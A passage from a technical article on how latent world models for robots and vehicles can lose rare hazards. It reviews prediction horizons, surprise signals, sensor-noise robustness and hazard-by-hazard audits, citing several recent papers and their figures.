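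If one clip in 10,000 really led to a collision, a model with these rates would produce more than 100 false collisions for every true one, even though its false-collision rate is only 1%. The imagined videos therefore give a poor estimate of crash risk, but they can still help to choose between two actions. In six trials, the team moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van and used each model to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model selected braking every time and Vista selected it 30% of the time. Before the crossing, the new model selected braking unnecessarily in 10% of decisions. It takes about 23 seconds to generate each video, so it can't yet run in a moving vehicle.

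We can't credit the accident footage with the whole improvement, because the new model's loss also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The experiment also provides little evidence about lost features. The baseline models usually still showed the other vehicle, so their main fault was predicting badly what would happen to it.

Synthetic accidents are an alternative if they are realistic. *CounterScene* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes, reports that other generators either kept the original safe behaviour or made vehicles wander implausibly. *SAFER* (2026) obtains failures from partly trained driving agents and scripted disturbances, and simulates each failure through to its consequences. An expert then labels every state with the right action and its value. The resulting model reportedly predicts collisions in recorded driving without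 false alarms, although the expert's labels are a form of supervision.

### More features and other time steps

A larger representation has room for weaker eigenvectors, but the number of features needed can grow quickly. As in the swinging load example, polynomial features of position can take up the space first. If a robot's position along one axis is a Gaussian variable with eigenvalue 0.9, 65 of these features rank ahead of the brief hazard. With two such axes, 2,210 do, so a model with 192 features could represent the hazard with one axis but not with two.

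Extra features also increase sample error, and Pendharkar found that they barely helped with an unpredictable cue. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel's planning performance soon stops improving as the representation grows. Their tasks contained no rare hazards, so a designer who stopped adding features when performance levelled off wouldn't know whether the model had kept any information about such hazards.

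Changing how far ahead the model predicts has a different effect. Predicting $\tau$ steps ahead raises every eigenvalue to the power $\tau$:

| Feature | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Lasting hazard | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Brief hazard | −0.001 | 0.000001 | about 0 |
| Shutter that switches at every step | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A longer step favours the lasting hazard over the rooms and removes what little remained of the brief hazard. If the longer step spans an even number of the original steps, the shutter is back where it started each time, so a method that keeps the smoothest features would rank it first instead of last.

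A shorter time step raises the eigenvalues of brief hazards, but not enough to move them above slower features. Suppose an open hatch is equally likely to close at any moment and stays open for one second on average. At one frame per second, the hatch's eigenvalue is about 0.37, compared with 0.9 for the room. At ten frames per second, the values are 0.905 and 0.990. Dropping the hatch adds 17% as much squared error as dropping the room at the slower rate and 84% as much at the faster one, so an encoder with one free feature would still keep the room.

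Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, studied how a longer prediction horizon affects a trained network. In their simplest task, an agent stands at one of $S$ positions on a line and jumps up to $A$ positions in either direction. They call $A$ the prediction horizon. The network receives the position and the jump, and predicts the new position. Each position has its own arbitrary code, so the codes don't show which positions are neighbours.

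With a short horizon, the network predicted correctly but its last hidden layer had no clear order. When $A$ was large enough relative to $S$, the layer arranged the positions along a line and used fewer dimensions. Part of the explanation is that long jumps make the best linear predictor simpler. For a circular version of the task, Ratzon and Barak derive an estimate of its effective number of dimensions:

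$$\frac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)}.$$

With 100 positions, this falls from about 32 for jumps of one position to about 2 for jumps of up to 20. Deep networks already tend towards solutions with few dimensions, so they learn the simple one. The longest horizon wasn't always best, since in one type of network the number of dimensions was lowest when $A$ was about half of $S$ and rose again beyond that.

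These results suggest that a longer horizon helps a model learn the layout of an environment. They don't show that it would help with hazards. In the main task only the agent's position changes, so no hatch opens or closes. A representation with fewer dimensions may also have less room for local details.

### Surprise as a warning

A world model can compare its prediction with the encoder's output for the next image. A large difference, or *surprise*, might serve as a signal to stop the robot. But this works only if the encoder represents the event. If it has discarded the information about the hatch, surprise stays low until the robot falls.

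The filters that check a robot's plans can have the same weakness. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that these filters can miss both new and known failures because the world model's predictions for unfamiliar situations are too optimistic.

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's surprise signal by suddenly moving an object to a random place or changing its colour. In all three environments, surprise rose significantly after the move but not after the colour change. They take this as a sign of physical understanding, but it would be a weakness if the colour mattered for safety, as a warning lamp's does.

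The contrast between surprise at a sudden move and surprise at a colour change is also weaker in some measurements. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) introduces Fork-JEPA, which learns from pairs of futures that begin in the same state with different actions. In the two-room task, LeWorldModel's surprise signal was only 1.3 times as large for a sudden move as for a colour change, compared with 7.5 times for Fork-JEPA. In the other two tasks, the ratios were 2.5 and 1.9 for LeWorldModel, and 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA.

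Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) report a more demanding test in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They showed V-JEPA 2, a large video model, a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at platform height, which is possible only on the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only through the opening.

The model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, in both scenes. A ball that passed through a solid platform was therefore less surprising than one that landed on it. Hristov and colleagues also set an alarm threshold using separate scenes, and it flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every ball that landed normally. Its accuracy, averaged over possible and impossible events, was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

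In any case, a surprise signal doesn't measure danger. A robot that has often seen the hatch open may predict it well enough that the signal isn't triggered, while harmless flickering light triggers it constantly.

### Surprise recognition in CARLA and Safety Gymnasium

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., CVPR 2026) uses surprise to protect agents from faulty sensors. It tests the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, where agents pursue goals and are also meant to avoid collisions and hazardous areas.

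If an agent has several sensors, the method searches for a combination that causes little surprise and ignores the rest. If the agent has a single camera, the method measures how badly the model reconstructs each image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the method tries to remove the noise. If that fails, it discards the image and uses the model's prediction instead.

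In both environments, agents using this method generally kept higher scores than the alternatives as sensors failed. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also tests discarding images based on surprise in a four-lane driving task. With surprise, average scores at a noise proportion of 0.75 ranged from 72 to 276 across five types of corruption. With an image classifier trained to recognise only Gaussian noise, the score was 572 for that type but −578 for glare. Scores varied widely between runs in both cases.

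These experiments test sensor noise, not hazards. Safety Gymnasium contains hazardous areas, but Zollicoffer and colleagues changed only the camera images, by adding glare, jitter or blocked regions. The method could be dangerous if the surprising event is real. A robot that has never seen the hatch open might discard the image that shows it and carry on as if the hatch were shut.

A small test in the supplement comes closer to hazards, measuring how often the car failed when it faced an unfamiliar event. The failure rate was 100% with no special response, 63% with a fixed cautious response such as pulling over, and 8% when the car also rejected surprising observations. So a surprise signal may be useful if it makes the agent act cautiously as well as ignore the image.

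### Auditing a model hazard by hazard

Since each remedy can fail without any sign in the training loss, a designer needs to check for each hazard separately. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) ran such a check in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In their first task, a robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A linear probe on the representation of colour images detected overheating with 87% accuracy, but its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe examples, was only 63%. With an infrared camera, the figures were 97% and 98%.

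Kim and colleagues also estimate that the representation removes 22% of the uncertainty about safety with colour images and 80% with infrared. Consistent with these estimates, the robot's safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but lifted it every time with both cameras.

Running the same probe on an untrained encoder helps show whether a low score comes from the image or from training, as it did for the ball in Pong. If the encoder dropped the hazard, designers can try adding safety labels to the world model's training, or training a separate encoder on those labels and running it beside the world model. Mootz and colleagues mention both repairs.

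An audit should also run the model forward and check its predictions of each hazard, because probing the present state is not enough. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A probe detected spills with 99% accuracy once they had happened. But for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one, because the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full.

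The wax task shows that the two checks can give different results. Kim and colleagues trained another model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The probe-based estimate didn't improve (15%), but predictions 16 steps ahead did. Their F1 score, for which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.90 to 0.94. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

Evaluations should report results for each hazard as well as the average, because the average can improve while one hazard gets worse, as happened with the cactus when Karmann and colleagues tuned LeWorldModel. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026), a position paper with no experiments, goes further and proposes judging world models by the decisions they support. It suggests measuring how many of the critical possible futures a model includes, how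 often the model detects evidence that should change the action, and how often it accepts unsafe actions or hesitates needlessly. A designer could test whether a possible future matters by removing it and checking whether the ranking of actions changes.

Finally, planning tests should begin close to the hazard and include matching trials without the danger. Kim and colleagues did this with full and empty bottles, after adjusting each model's alarm threshold to limit spills. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials whether or not it had a touch sensor, so these trials alone would have made the two models look equally good. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot went ahead in 60% of trials with the sensor and 18% without it.

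Starting trials near the hazard also makes the test practical. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls into an open hatch less than 1% of the time, a designer needs 299 trials in a row without a fall. If the trials start in ordinary places and only one in a thousand leads to an open hatch, the same evidence takes about 299,000 trials.
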